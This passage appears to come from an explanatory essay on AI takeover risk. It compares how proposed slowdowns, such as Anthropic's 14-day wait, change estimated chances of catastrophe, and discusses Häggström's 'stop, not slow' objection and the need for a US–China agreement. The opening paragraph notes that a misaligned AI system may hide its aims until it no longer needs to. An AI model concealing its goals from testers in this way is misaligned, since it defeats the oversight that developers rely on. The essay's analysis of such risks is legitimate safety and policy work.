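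Kokotajlo expects alignment to take more than a year for several reasons. A clever system with the wrong aims may hide them until it no longer needs to, so researchers can't simply test for the problem and fix it. Developers may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat training with a different design. A safe system may also take longer to build than an unsafe one.

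He doesn't think safety research advances at a fixed rate. He suspects even a decade would be too short if only humans did the research. But a billion AI researchers as good as humans, working a hundred times as fast and honestly trying to help, might solve the problem in a few years. On this view, the first years of a slowdown reduce the risk less than the later ones, and are valuable mainly for producing AI researchers that people can trust. No single row of the table matches such a path.

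The measures Amodei has proposed so far would produce a delay of much less than a year. Lifland reports his group's model's predictions for when AI will be able to do nearly all white-collar work. The last column converts each delay into a probability by treating it as a pause at the start of Gan's takeoff, with research removing 8.3 percent a month.

| Measure | Predicted delay | Chance of catastrophe |
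|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75% |
| 60 to 90-day wait before using new models for AI research | 3.5 to 5 months | 60–64% |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 4 weeks | 72% |

In the model, the six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. In Gan's scenario, a postponement of two or three days would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about a quarter of a percentage point. The predictions for the two waiting periods are medians with wide uncertainty, and the first also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

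The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects to merely slowing down when the only safe choice is to stop. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

The edge of a canyon doesn't move, however, so g is zero in this comparison. If the edge moved away at 54 km/h (g = 0.6), a driver who hadn't yet reached it could safely follow at 50 km/h but not at 85 km/h. Häggström's advice to stop is right if safety research achieves almost nothing, or if nobody can tell whether the car has already gone over the edge.

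Disagreement about productivity also leads to disagreement about diplomacy. If the United States can delay for only about a year before China catches up, acting alone could reduce the risk to 40 percent if productivity is 8.3 percent a month, but only to 67 percent if it is 2.1 percent. Someone who believes the lower productivity figure needs an agreement with China to gain the other nine years of delay. Amodei also wants international coordination, but Lifland points out that Amodei says little about it in his second essay and seems to think an American slowdown could be enough.

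A long agreement has a danger of its own, because companies would keep accumulating chips while it lasted. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the agreement collapsed, companies could race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. His solution is for the countries to destroy the data centres built since signing.
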